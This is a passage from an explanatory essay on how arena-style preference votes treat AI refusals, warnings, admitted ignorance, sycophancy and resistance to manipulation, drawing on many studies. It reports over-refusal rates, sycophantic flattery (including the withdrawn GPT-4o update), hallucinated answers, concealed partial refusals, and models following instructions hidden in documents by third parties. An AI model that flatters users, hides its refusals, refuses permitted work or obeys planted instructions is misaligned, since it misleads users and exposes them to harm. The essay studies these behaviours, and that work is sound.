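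Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer that did well with participants, which they call partial compliance. They define it as a response that talks around the subject without specifics and never discloses that anything is being withheld. Yet participants rated it slightly more transparent than the refusal that gave reasons, at 4.4 against 4.3. A developer who tuned a model to please raters like these would be teaching it to conceal its refusals. Such answers would also be hard to find in arena data, because Pasch's classifier was trained on responses identifiable by phrases like "I cannot", so the measured penalty is for open refusals.

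The experiment also bears on whether people forgive a justified refusal. Zheng and colleagues report that motive hardly affected the ratings overall, and that people with a malicious motive took refusals worse than people with an innocent one. Their published coefficients imply the opposite of the second claim. The regression includes a separate term, worth −0.80 on the satisfaction scale, for cases where the chatbot refused an innocent request or granted a malicious one, but the paper's comparison omits it. With that term included, a bare refusal lowers satisfaction by 3.9 points compared with a full answer when the motive is innocent, and by about 3 when it is malicious. The other three kinds of refusal show the same pattern.

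Participants were somewhat more tolerant of a refusal when the motive justified it, which agrees with Pasch's reading of the flagged prompts. The effect was small, but the setting may explain that. People were acting out a motive that a researcher had assigned, and the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work. Refusing to explain vaccines looks absurd whoever is asking. The study can't show how people react when a chatbot refuses a plainly dangerous request.

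### When rivals refuse less

The votes a model loses by refusing also depend on the models it competes with. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this with arena votes and a discrete choice model, which economists use to infer how much people value each feature of a product from the choices they make. In their version, users choose whether to send a safe or a risky prompt, then choose the model that gives the best response, knowing that a model may refuse.

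They found that proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more. Weaker open-source models could compete for the risky prompts that proprietary models refused, so strict moderation by the leading companies made the market less concentrated. Requiring everyone to follow the same moderation policy could remove this advantage and help the proprietary models.

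As an invented example, suppose a strong model wins 60% of its battles against a weaker one, counting ties as half a win, which gives it a 70-point lead. Now suppose one prompt in ten is risky, and the strong model refuses all of these while the weaker one answers them. If refusing lowers the strong model's win rate on those prompts by 35 percentage points, to 25%, its overall win rate falls to 56.5% and its lead to 45 points. If the weaker model then starts refusing the same prompts, the two tie on them and the lead rises to 63 points. The drop attributed to the strong model's safety training would shrink from 25 points to 7, although only the weaker model changed.

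It is harder to predict how much business the developer would lose because of refusals, since customers choose their models and arena visitors don't. Much depends on how customers choose. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses arena votes to estimate the value of chatbots to consumers, and considers two extreme cases. If users pick the best model for each prompt, a cautious developer would lose only the prompts that its model refuses. If they commit to a single company for everything, the developer could lose all of a customer's business over a few refusals.

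### Votes since 2024

No published study appears to measure the refusal penalty in arena votes from 2025 or 2026. Fradkin and colleagues, in a paper published on 30 November 2026, have nearly the right data. They analysed 128,317 battles from the summers of 2024 and 2025 and recorded thirteen features of each response, including its length, its formatting and how tentative it sounds, but not whether it is a refusal. If a model in their data refuses often, the effect will show up partly in other measures, such as the accuracy score that an AI judge gave each response, and partly in a general term for how much voters like that model, and in both it would look like a lack of quality.

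Their method would suit a study of refusals well because it treats "both bad" as a separate verdict. If refusals were also marked, it could show how often visitors reject both responses when both models decline. Pasch's data can't show this if "both bad" votes are merged with ties, as seems likely.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) seems to contradict Pasch. It examined preference judgements that Anthropic released for training models and found refusals in 72–73% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. It concludes that refusing makes little difference to people's preferences. But the dataset includes many ordinary requests for help, so a refusal rate above 70% is hard to believe. A method that mistakes many ordinary answers for refusals would hide any real difference between the two groups.

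Current models still differ widely in how often they refuse, at least on sensitive subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 leading models identical prompts about biological research in May 2026 and used a panel of three language models to decide which responses were refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The test sorts its prompts in advance into benign, borderline and dual-use ones, which is a better guide to over-refusal than a flag that software attaches afterwards. It also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse, but three models failed to refuse them.

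Anthropic's models refused far more often than the others. The researchers attribute this mainly to the service customers use to access the models, so training may explain little of it.

Differences of this size may have little effect on an arena score. If 1% of visitors' prompts were about this kind of biology and voters still punished refusals as they did in 2023 and 2024, the gap in refusals between the most and least restrictive of the 19 models would separate their scores by a little over 2 points. On a site for biologists, where half the prompts might be of this kind, it would separate them by more than 100 points.

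## How voters treat warnings, hedging and admitted ignorance

Most careful answers aren't refusals. A model asked for a betting formula may supply one with a disclaimer that it doesn't encourage gambling. It may hedge with words such as "probably", advise the user to see a doctor, or answer only part of the question. It can also abstain, admitting that it doesn't know the answer instead of guessing. Safety training can encourage any of these habits, and like refusals, they may lose a model votes.

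Abstaining gives the user no answer, so it falls under what Pasch calls a technical refusal. Voters are more forgiving of warnings and hedging, which still give the user something to use.

### Disclaimers in arena votes

Pasch's classifier labeled 1,235 responses as ethical disclaimers, in which the model raises a moral or legal concern but still attempts the task. It labeled 5,730 as technical disclaimers, in which the model states a limit before attempting the task. For example, a model says it can't be sure of Real Madrid's line-up and then suggests one. The table compares both kinds with refusals. Its last column converts the regression results into Arena points, counting ties as half a win.

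| Response | Won, all battles | Won against ordinary answers | Change in chance of winning, with controls | Arena points lost per 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% | −7 points | 0.6 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% | −10 points | 0.7 |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% | −21 points | 1.3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% | −37 points | 2.4 |

Ethical disclaimers won only 27% of battles against ordinary answers, whereas an ordinary answer facing another ordinary answer wins about 35%. Disclaimers have a slightly higher overall win rate than ordinary answers in the first column (38% versus 36%), in large part because they often faced weak opponents. A prompt that makes one model add a moral warning often makes the other refuse, and refusals lose to almost anything.

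The gap between 38% and 27% roughly shows how unusual the disclaimers' opponents were. If ethical disclaimers won 60% of their battles against responses other than ordinary answers, a third of their opponents must have been refusals or other disclaimers. Refusals and disclaimers make up 13% of responses in the data as a whole.

In the regression, which accounts for the other model's response, an ethical disclaimer lowers the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Technical disclaimers appear to do slightly worse, but the two estimates are too close to tell apart.

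Even 7 points may overstate how much voters dislike the warning itself, because the regression compares responses of equal length. If a hundred-word answer uses thirty words for a warning, only seventy are left for help, and voters may be reacting to the reduced help. Pasch also notes that disclaimers often come with partial or hypothetical answers. In practice, a warning usually makes an answer longer, and longer answers win more often, so the added length may offset some of the lost votes.

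The classifier also had few examples of ethical disclaimers to train on. They made up 2.9% of the 3,500 responses that Pasch labelled by hand, or about 100, and about 70 of those were used for training. Since the labelled battles all contained stock phrases, the classifier may have labelled a warning in plainer words, such as "check with your doctor before mixing these", as an ordinary answer.

### Warnings without the stock phrases

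Researchers can study plainer warnings in a different set of ratings, from the PRISM project. In late 2023, the project asked people from many countries to write a prompt and rate the answers of up to four models from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who also found arena voters growing harsher over time, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings by 1,396 people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026).

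Researchers counted phrases from two lists in each answer. One list contained words of caution, such as "please be careful", "consult a" and "risk", and the other contained refusals and stock disclaimers, such as "I am unable to provide" and "as an AI". They then compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model, the length of the answer and several other features. An increase of one standard deviation in refusal and disclaimer language was associated with a rating 2.1 points lower. The same increase in words of caution was associated with a change of 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An equivalent increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher.

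This suggests that voters penalize a model little for warnings about the subject but somewhat more for announcing that it is an AI. But the word lists are crude. "Risk" counts as caution even in an answer explaining investment risk, and participants did not find answers with more of these words any safer. A poor measure of caution would show no effect even if people disliked caution. The other list mixes outright refusals with disclaimers, so the 2.1 points can't be attributed to either one alone.

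Participants said they cared about safety, rating its importance at 80 out of 100 on average. But those who valued it more than other qualities did not give measurably higher ratings to answers with words of caution. People may want a safe chatbot but not see an extra warning as evidence that it is safe.

These findings concern models from 2023 and early 2024, but warnings remain common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 41 models and collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions. An AI judge found that 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, rising to 95% when the question came from a patient or caregiver.

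Advice that nearly every model gives can hardly affect a ranking, because both answers in a battle will usually contain it. Disclaimers that the model is not a doctor or not qualified to advise vary more between models. Only 11% of the answers in *Curbside Chatbots* contained one, and 21 models included them in less than 2% of their answers, but Qwen 3.5 Plus included them in 91%. If 1% of an arena's prompts were like those in the study, and voters still treated disclaimers as they did in Pasch's data, Qwen would lose about 0.6 points because of its disclaimers.

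### When doctors vote

Unlike most arena visitors, doctors can judge whether a medical warning is justified. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, analysed 26,804 votes by at least 736 clinicians on the answers of 13 models. The clinicians chose the better of two anonymous answers to a medical question and scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

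The researchers tried to predict the vote in 5,168 comparisons with complete data, using three sets of features, one set at a time. They measured success with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictions are no better than a coin toss and 1 if they are certain and always right. The pseudo-R² was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness scores, 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, and 0.0002 for refusal and escalation (advice to pass the case on or seek further care).

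Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety and that surface features influence votes slightly more than safety does. Their figures give this only limited support. The pseudo-R² with all the features together was 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate values, so safety and surface features largely explain the same votes. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, since an answer that omits a danger sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

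The individual votes agree well with the safety scores. Clinicians voted for the answer they themselves had scored as more harmful in only 4% of comparisons. They scored the two answers equally in another 42%, and chose the one they considered safer in the remaining 54%. When the harmlessness scores differed, the vote therefore went to the safer answer 93% of the time. The paper adds the 4% and the 42% together and reports that 46% of votes carry no positive safety signal, but in the 42% there was no safer answer to choose. The agreement may be somewhat overstated, because the same person voted and gave the scores, and may have scored the chosen answer generously.

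The paper also compares whole models as evidence. GPT-OSS-120B came first in the clinicians' votes, although 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were negative. The paper contrasts this with 7.2% for a more conservative model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in the votes, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

Across the twelve models in the paper's main table, the preference score and the rate of harmful answers are almost unrelated. Their correlation, calculated from the table, is about −0.06, although a figure in the paper gives −0.61. Some models answered only written questions, while others also had to interpret images such as heart traces, on which GPT-4o failed 53% of the time. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on which cases it received, which weakens the support that the near-zero correlation seems to give the paper's title.

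Clinicians seldom saw cautious answers, so the figure of 0.0002 doesn't show that they are indifferent to caution. The models refused in about 1.5% of answers, recommended escalation in slightly fewer, and almost never abstained. They did not become noticeably more careful on harder cases. On longer case descriptions, the share of inaccurate answers rose from 24% to 39%, while abstentions fell from 0.16% to zero.

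If 1.5% of answers are refusals, at most 3% of comparisons pair a refusal with another kind of answer. Even if refusals lost all those votes, their pseudo-R² would be only about 0.03. The gap between 0.0002 and 0.551 therefore reflects how rare refusals were more than how clinicians felt about them.

Still, 0.0002 is low even by that standard. Ethical refusals in Pasch's data lost 86% of the battles that had a winner, and the same loss rate here would give about 0.012. If 0.0002 is accurate, refusals lost only about 55% of these votes. Clinicians may be more tolerant than arena visitors, but the labels may also be wrong. Simple text rules identified the cautious answers, and the published rates can't all be correct for the same set of answers. Elhassan and colleagues report that between 1.1% and 1.4% of answers recommended escalation when they split the data by question length, but between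 5.1% and 7.5% when they split it by answer length.

### A false answer or none

When a model doesn't know something and doesn't admit it, it often makes up a plausible answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find hallucinations or admissions of ignorance more satisfying. In February 2026, they recruited 599 people in the United States and showed each of them a chatbot's responses to 18 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether swallowing chewing gum is dangerous.

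GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question in advance, both two sentences long. One group saw nine of each. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals among the 18 responses, with equal numbers of true and false answers making up the rest. The refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. For half of these groups it also gave a reason, which was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5:

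| Group | True answer | False answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.8 | 3.0 | |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

People found false answers much more satisfying than refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining the refusal closed about two-fifths of this gap. When there were four refusals, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

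Training a model on these ratings would teach it never to abstain. Even a guess that was certain to be wrong would be rated about 3.0, against 1.9 for the best-rated kind of refusal. Satisfaction would fall even if the model abstained only when it would otherwise be wrong. Replacing two of the nine false answers with explained refusals, while keeping every true answer, would lower the average from 3.38 to about 3.26.

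Nahar and colleagues stress that participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. On average, participants did rate false answers lower for accuracy, at about 3.1 compared with 3.9 for true ones. But 3.1 is the middle of the scale, and the average may combine people who believed the answer with people who recognised it was false. The high satisfaction could come mainly from those who believed it. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check this by looking at how satisfied people were with the answers they themselves had rated inaccurate.

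When asked in general terms, participants approved of declining to answer. They gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, if the published average is the raw score, as it probably is. They were neutral (3.0) on whether they would rather have some answer than none.

Participants who were less comfortable with uncertainty gave lower overall evaluations to systems that refused. This discomfort was measured before the test, when participants rated how well statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain" described them. Those who scored high were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

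### Caution or missing content?

Much of the penalty for refusing seems to come from the missing content. Pasch's voters punished an ethical refusal about five times as heavily as an ethical disclaimer, which raises the same kind of concern but attempts the task. The vague partial answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues point the same way, since they contained no refusal or warning and still satisfied people less than full answers did. (Such answers probably have little effect on current rankings. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models rarely gave them of their own accord.)

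People respond to how a model answers as well as to how much it helps them. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction in that experiment and, when refusals were rare, in the one by Nahar and colleagues, even though the reason gave users none of what they asked for. None of these studies had people vote between two versions of an answer that differed only in a warning, which would directly measure how much the warning lowers an answer's share of votes.

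Voters' ability to tell when caution is useful may matter more than whether they dislike it. An arena visitor who asks about two obscure drugs probably doesn't know how they interact. If one answer admits ignorance and the other sounds sure but is invented, she can't tell that it is invented unless she looks it up. The clinicians were in a better position to judge. When they scored one answer higher for its handling of uncertainty, they voted for it 93% of the time, although here too it is a problem that the same person gave both the vote and the scores.

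Knowing a model's record could also help voters judge its answers, because if a model admits ignorance when it should, the answers it does give deserve more trust. Arena visitors can't learn that record, since they vote on a new anonymous pair each time.

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, each participant saw 18 responses from what appeared to be a single system. Participants whose system sometimes refused judged its other answers no more accurate than the other participants judged theirs. They were right, because in every group half of the answers the system did give were false. The experiment shows that refusing doesn't make users think a chatbot is more accurate when it isn't, but it can't show whether they would notice if a chatbot really did abstain instead of making mistakes.

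Refusals didn't measurably damage the chatbot's reputation either. After the session, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, and the five groups' average ratings did not differ reliably. Arena voters judge individual responses but never the whole system, so their votes may exaggerate how much a model's admissions of ignorance would put off a regular user.

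## How voters treat resistance to manipulation

Developers also train models to resist manipulation. Whether this resistance loses votes depends on who is manipulating the model. A visitor who wants something the developer has forbidden may make up a story or argue until one of the two models gives in. Because he also judges the answers, he has good reason to vote for that model.

Another visitor asks for nothing forbidden, but insists on a false belief or shows the models her poem in the hope of praise. She might say that she prefers honesty and still vote for the flattering answer because it is nicer to read.

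The voter can also be the target of manipulation. He may ask for a summary of a document in which somebody has hidden instructions to the model, perhaps to praise a product. If one model follows them and the other doesn't, he probably can't tell, so the model that protected him gets no credit for it.

### Voters who want the rules broken

The closest evidence on visitors who want a model to break its rules comes from Pasch's flagged prompts, where ethical refusals lost about four times as often as they won. Many of those visitors presumably asked openly, and people who try to deceive a model may be less forgiving. In the extreme case where they always vote for the model that gave in, the model that resisted would win none of these battles instead of half, which would lower its score by 3.5 Arena points for every 1% of prompts that are manipulation attempts.

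Resisting manipulation, like other refusals, loses a model votes only when the rival model complies, so a developer loses the most votes from robustness fine-tuning when its competitors have done less of it.

Pasch's results give little evidence about how voters judge a model that resists sustained pressure. Pasch analysed only single-turn battles, which were about 86% of the dataset. A visitor can try a trick in one prompt, but it takes several turns to keep insisting after a refusal. The penalty Pasch measured is therefore for declining a first request. A visitor who has argued for five turns might resent the final refusal more, or might have come to expect it.

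### Do people prefer a model that agrees?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people prefer sycophantic answers, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

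The same researchers showed crowd-workers two replies to someone who had stated a misconception. One corrected the mistake and explained it, while the other agreed persuasively. The workers usually chose the correction, though less reliably for hard misconceptions. Unlike these workers, who were judging a stranger's mistake, an arena visitor would be judging a correction of her own.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who got the agreeable version rated its responses 0.46 points higher (about 9%) and their own likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher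 (13%). They were also about 1 point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

In a companion experiment, 804 people each read a prepared conflict and one response, and the agreeable response again scored 9% higher for quality. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

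Each of these participants rated one model instead of choosing between two. The published margin of error implies that ratings in the live experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that much spread, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other version about 59% of the time.

That figure compares approval with condemnation, though, and most models that avoid flattering their users don't condemn them either. The researchers instructed the disagreeing version to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants must have been criticized unfairly and given lower ratings as a result.

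*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral model. In the part of the study most like an arena, 500 people described a personal situation and had three turns of conversation with each of three unlabelled models. The sycophantic model affirmed the user's views, the neutral one stayed impartial and the third challenged them. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one.

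The published test statistic implies that 273 people chose the sycophantic model and that the other two models got 125 and 102 votes, though it doesn't show which of them came second. If the people who chose the third-place model had instead split between the top two in the same proportion as everyone else, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the sycophantic model would beat the runner-up 69% of the time, a lead of 136 Arena points. If they had all chosen the runner-up, the lead would be 32 points.

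People who chose the sycophantic model tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. One weakness of the comparison is that the neutral answers may also have been stiffer, because the researchers produced them by having a model remove validating language from a first draft.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked regularly with one of the models. Those with the sycophantic model felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, but they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A vote at the end of a chat would reflect how understood and helped people felt, but would miss this lower satisfaction with their social lives.

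### Lower ratings without lower ability

A firm model might get lower ratings because firmness has made it less capable. Naveed and Fain (2026) checked this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by giving copies of GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. They told one copy to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Another had no such instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the firm copy scored 53.0% and the ordinary copy 54.3%. Under repeated pressure to accept a wrong answer, the firm copy ended with the right answer 82% of the time and the ordinary copy 60%.

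The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of four versions of the model about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, people rated the firm copy lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The firm copy knew almost as much as the ordinary one and was harder to mislead, but it would seem a much worse model to anyone who read those ratings as a measure of ability.

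Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and a four-day week is a matter of opinion, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. They also couldn't separate the effect of the model's disagreement from that of its tone, and voters reward a positive tone in itself.

The other two versions had instructions to flatter users, one mildly and one strongly, and neither earned significantly better ratings than the ordinary copy. That copy already agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on tests where a model unaffected by those views would score 50%. People may want only as much agreement as ordinary models already give. If so, a developer would lose votes by making a model firmer but gain few by making it more sycophantic.

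### Agreement in arena votes

A model should agree with a user who is right, so voters who prefer agreeable answers don't necessarily prefer sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two preferences in 12,759 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader assessed whether the claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table leaves out battles in which both answers got the same agreement score. Its last column converts the results to Arena points, ignoring ties.

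| Difference between the answers | Share of battles | How often voters chose that answer | Arena points per 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed more with the user | 48% | 59% | +0.6 |
| Only one agreed when it should have challenged the user | 20% | 55% | +0.4 |
| Only one pushed back when the user was right | 9% | 26% | −1.7 |

Voters preferred responses that agreed with the user, but only slightly when the agreement was unwarranted. A model that corrected users on 1% of prompts while its rivals wrongly agreed would lose about 0.4 points. A model that refused the same share of prompts on ethical grounds would lose about six times as much.

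Voters' true preference for unwarranted agreement may be stronger than 55%. That figure is raw, and models that wrongly agree are probably weaker in other ways too, which would lose them votes. Three AI graders who assessed the same answers also agreed only moderately on which were wrongly agreeable (kappas of 0.39 to 0.52), and random labelling errors pull a figure like this towards 50%.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the conversation. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. Cheng and Ibrahim's experiments involved similar conversations, in which people talked about their own conduct. When the user made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, the less agreeable answer had a 3.5-point advantage. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 battles,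 which would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The 3.5-point advantage could therefore be due to chance, but the 23-point advantage is unlikely to be.

The preference isn't universal either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the same analysis on a dataset called Community Alignment, in which people in five countries compared answers for research into differing values. The more agreeable answer had an overall advantage of only 1.5 points there, and a disadvantage of 2.3 points on invalid moral claims.

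This preference could lower some models' scores much more than others'. The same researchers gave 14 models 3,298 prompts designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Claude 4.6 Opus wrongly agreed in about 0.2% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 48%. If a tenth of an arena's prompts were like these, and voters had the average preference in the table, Claude would lose a little under 2 points relative to Gemini because it wrongly agrees less often. On a site devoted to personal advice, the loss could be far larger.

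### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company released partly because users had preferred it and withdrew within days for being sycophantic. The release began on 24 April 2025. The update flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

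Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in A/B tests, which draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the new version. The company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

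OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User approval had also helped shape the model, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded it during training. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

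OpenAI did not publish the size of the users' preference, so it can't be converted into Arena points. The episode also doesn't prove that users liked the flattery, because the update changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data as well. Still, by OpenAI's own preference test, going back to the older, more candid version made ChatGPT worse. This shows that such a test can favour a model that the company running it then judges unfit to keep, even when the company has every reason to get the test right.

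Users' complaints also helped expose the problem within a weekend. People who use one model for several days may notice flattery that they would miss, or enjoy, in a single comparison.

### When the model should give way

These lost votes may not all reflect bias, because stubbornness is a fault too. Users are often right when they contradict a model, and a programmer who points out a real bug doesn't want the model to defend the original code. Some people who argue with a refusal are right as well. Someone who explains that she is testing the security of her own company's network may be telling the truth, and a model that can't take this into account is less useful to her.

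Training can produce this fault. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do both, which is called persuasion-balanced training. The researchers tested the models on equal numbers of attempts to talk them out of right answers and out of wrong ones. Models trained only to resist kept more right answers but largely lost the ability to accept corrections, and their overall accuracy suffered. Models trained only to accept got better at taking corrections but worse at keeping right answers. Balanced training gave the best overall accuracy.

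Balanced training also helped models work together. When a strong Llama model discussed questions with a weaker one, their joint accuracy depended on which spoke first. Neither kind of one-sided training fixed this, and both made the team less accurate. Teams with balanced training did well whichever model spoke first.

How much a stubborn model loses depends on how often its users are right. If w is the share of challenges that are correct, A the share of correct challenges that the model accepts and R the share of incorrect ones that it resists, then

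accuracy after a challenge = w·A + (1 − w)·R

Suppose training raises R from 60% to 95% but lowers A from 70% to 20%. If half of all challenges are correct, accuracy falls from 65% to 57.5%. If only a fifth are correct, it rises from 62% to 80%. This training would therefore lower accuracy for expert users, who are usually right, and raise it for users who are usually mistaken.

A fall in accuracy is a loss of capability. Arena votes will seldom reflect it, because a model can refuse a correction only after the user replies to its first answer, and few battles in Pasch's dataset included such a reply. Single-turn votes therefore miss most of the damage done by crude resistance training and most of the benefit of good resistance training.

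Even in a longer battle, a voter may be unable to tell a model that is right to stand firm from one that is wrong to. In both cases, she believes she is right and sees a model that won't change its position. Her vote is a fair verdict on the model only if she can find out who was right. A programmer can do that by running the code, but no such test can show whether a voter treated her sister badly.

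The arena votes partly support the objection. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, answers that wrongly contradicted the user lost about three-quarters of their battles against answers that did not, while answers that wrongly agreed had only a small advantage. Much of the penalty for contradicting users therefore seems deserved, at least if the AI grader could tell when the user was right. The objection is weakest on moral and personal questions, where voters favoured agreement by a wide margin even when the grader judged the user to be wrong.

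### Manipulation the voter can't see

A voter's ability to find out the truth matters even more when a third party has hidden instructions in a document. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that people regularly chose better-written answers that contained a bias they had not been asked to look for.

Suppose two models summarise a product review containing a hidden instruction to recommend the product. One obeys the instruction and the other ignores it. If the summaries are otherwise equally good, each has about an even chance of winning, so resisting the instruction adds nothing to a model's score. If robustness fine-tuning has also made the second model's prose a little duller, that model will lose votes, and its score will fall even though the training made it better at resisting manipulation.

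Voters would notice some failures. An answer that suddenly changes the subject or praises the product absurdly would probably lose. A model could also say that it had found hidden instructions and ignored them, so voters could credit it for that. But they might just as easily see this as another unwanted warning, and none of these experiments tested how people react to such announcements.

Arena visitors also give models few chances to show this kind of resistance. Their prompts in the early data were usually short, which leaves little room for a document with anything hidden in it. And when an attack succeeds, the user may vote before he experiences the harm, such as buying the product or discovering that the model has passed on his private information.

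## Who writes the prompts and who votes

Arena visitors write the prompts and vote on the answers, so who visits affects the ranking in two ways. A careful model has more occasions to refuse when visitors ask many risky questions, and it loses more of those votes when they resent refusals.

Not every visitor votes. Fradkin and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to vote when a response suits their tastes. Someone whose request both models refuse may close the page without voting, in which case those refusals don't affect the scores.

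### What people ask

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 135,634 battles from April to July 2025 into 400 topics. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a question people use to test models.

LMArena's own analysis of the same months, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, classes 26% of prompts as coding, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics. It classes 37% as "hard", meaning they meet most of a list of criteria such as complexity and domain knowledge. That share had risen, but LMArena had also changed the model that labels the prompts. In a trial, the new model identified 60% of the hard prompts and the old one 49%, so part of the rise may come from better labelling.

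People use arenas differently from how they use everyday chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena, notes that conversations there may be shorter and the prompts different. The site's publicity may also have encouraged questions about French culture.

The share of sensitive requests matters most for refusals, but it is poorly documented. Moderation software flagged 3% of requests in the arena's first year. *WildChat* (2024), which describes a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, allows a rough comparison with other chatbot use. The software flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's messages in that collection and 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations collected by the team behind the arena. The 4.12% figure comes from a sample of 1,000 and has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, so the true rates may not differ. Both rates measure what chatbots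 wrote, so they usually miss risky requests that the chatbot refused.

An arena could receive either more or fewer sensitive requests than a model gets in ordinary use. Visitors who come to test models may try forbidden requests out of curiosity. But LMSYS required visitors to agree that it could publish their conversations, which would discourage people from asking about their own illness or legal trouble.

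Refusals to discuss political or historical disputes had become rare by 2025. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about such disputes, and only 22 of the 2,316 responses were refusals, most of them to questions about China. Even if a single model had written all 22, they would have been about 0.4% of its responses and lowered its Arena score by about 1 point.

### The same model under another mix

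In Pasch's data on models from 2023 and early 2024, 2.66% of responses were ethical refusals, each of which cost about 0.35 of a win. A model that refuses at that rate loses 0.0266 × 0.35, or 0.0093, from its win rate, which is about 6.5 points of Arena score. If visitors asked more of the questions it refuses, it would lose more:

| Share of prompts the model refuses | Fall in win rate | Arena points lost |
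|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points | 1.2 |
| 2.66% | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 24 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 74 |

The model is the same in every row. It has the same skills and refuses the same requests, and only the visitors' questions differ. (The calculation assumes that its rivals answer what it refuses.)

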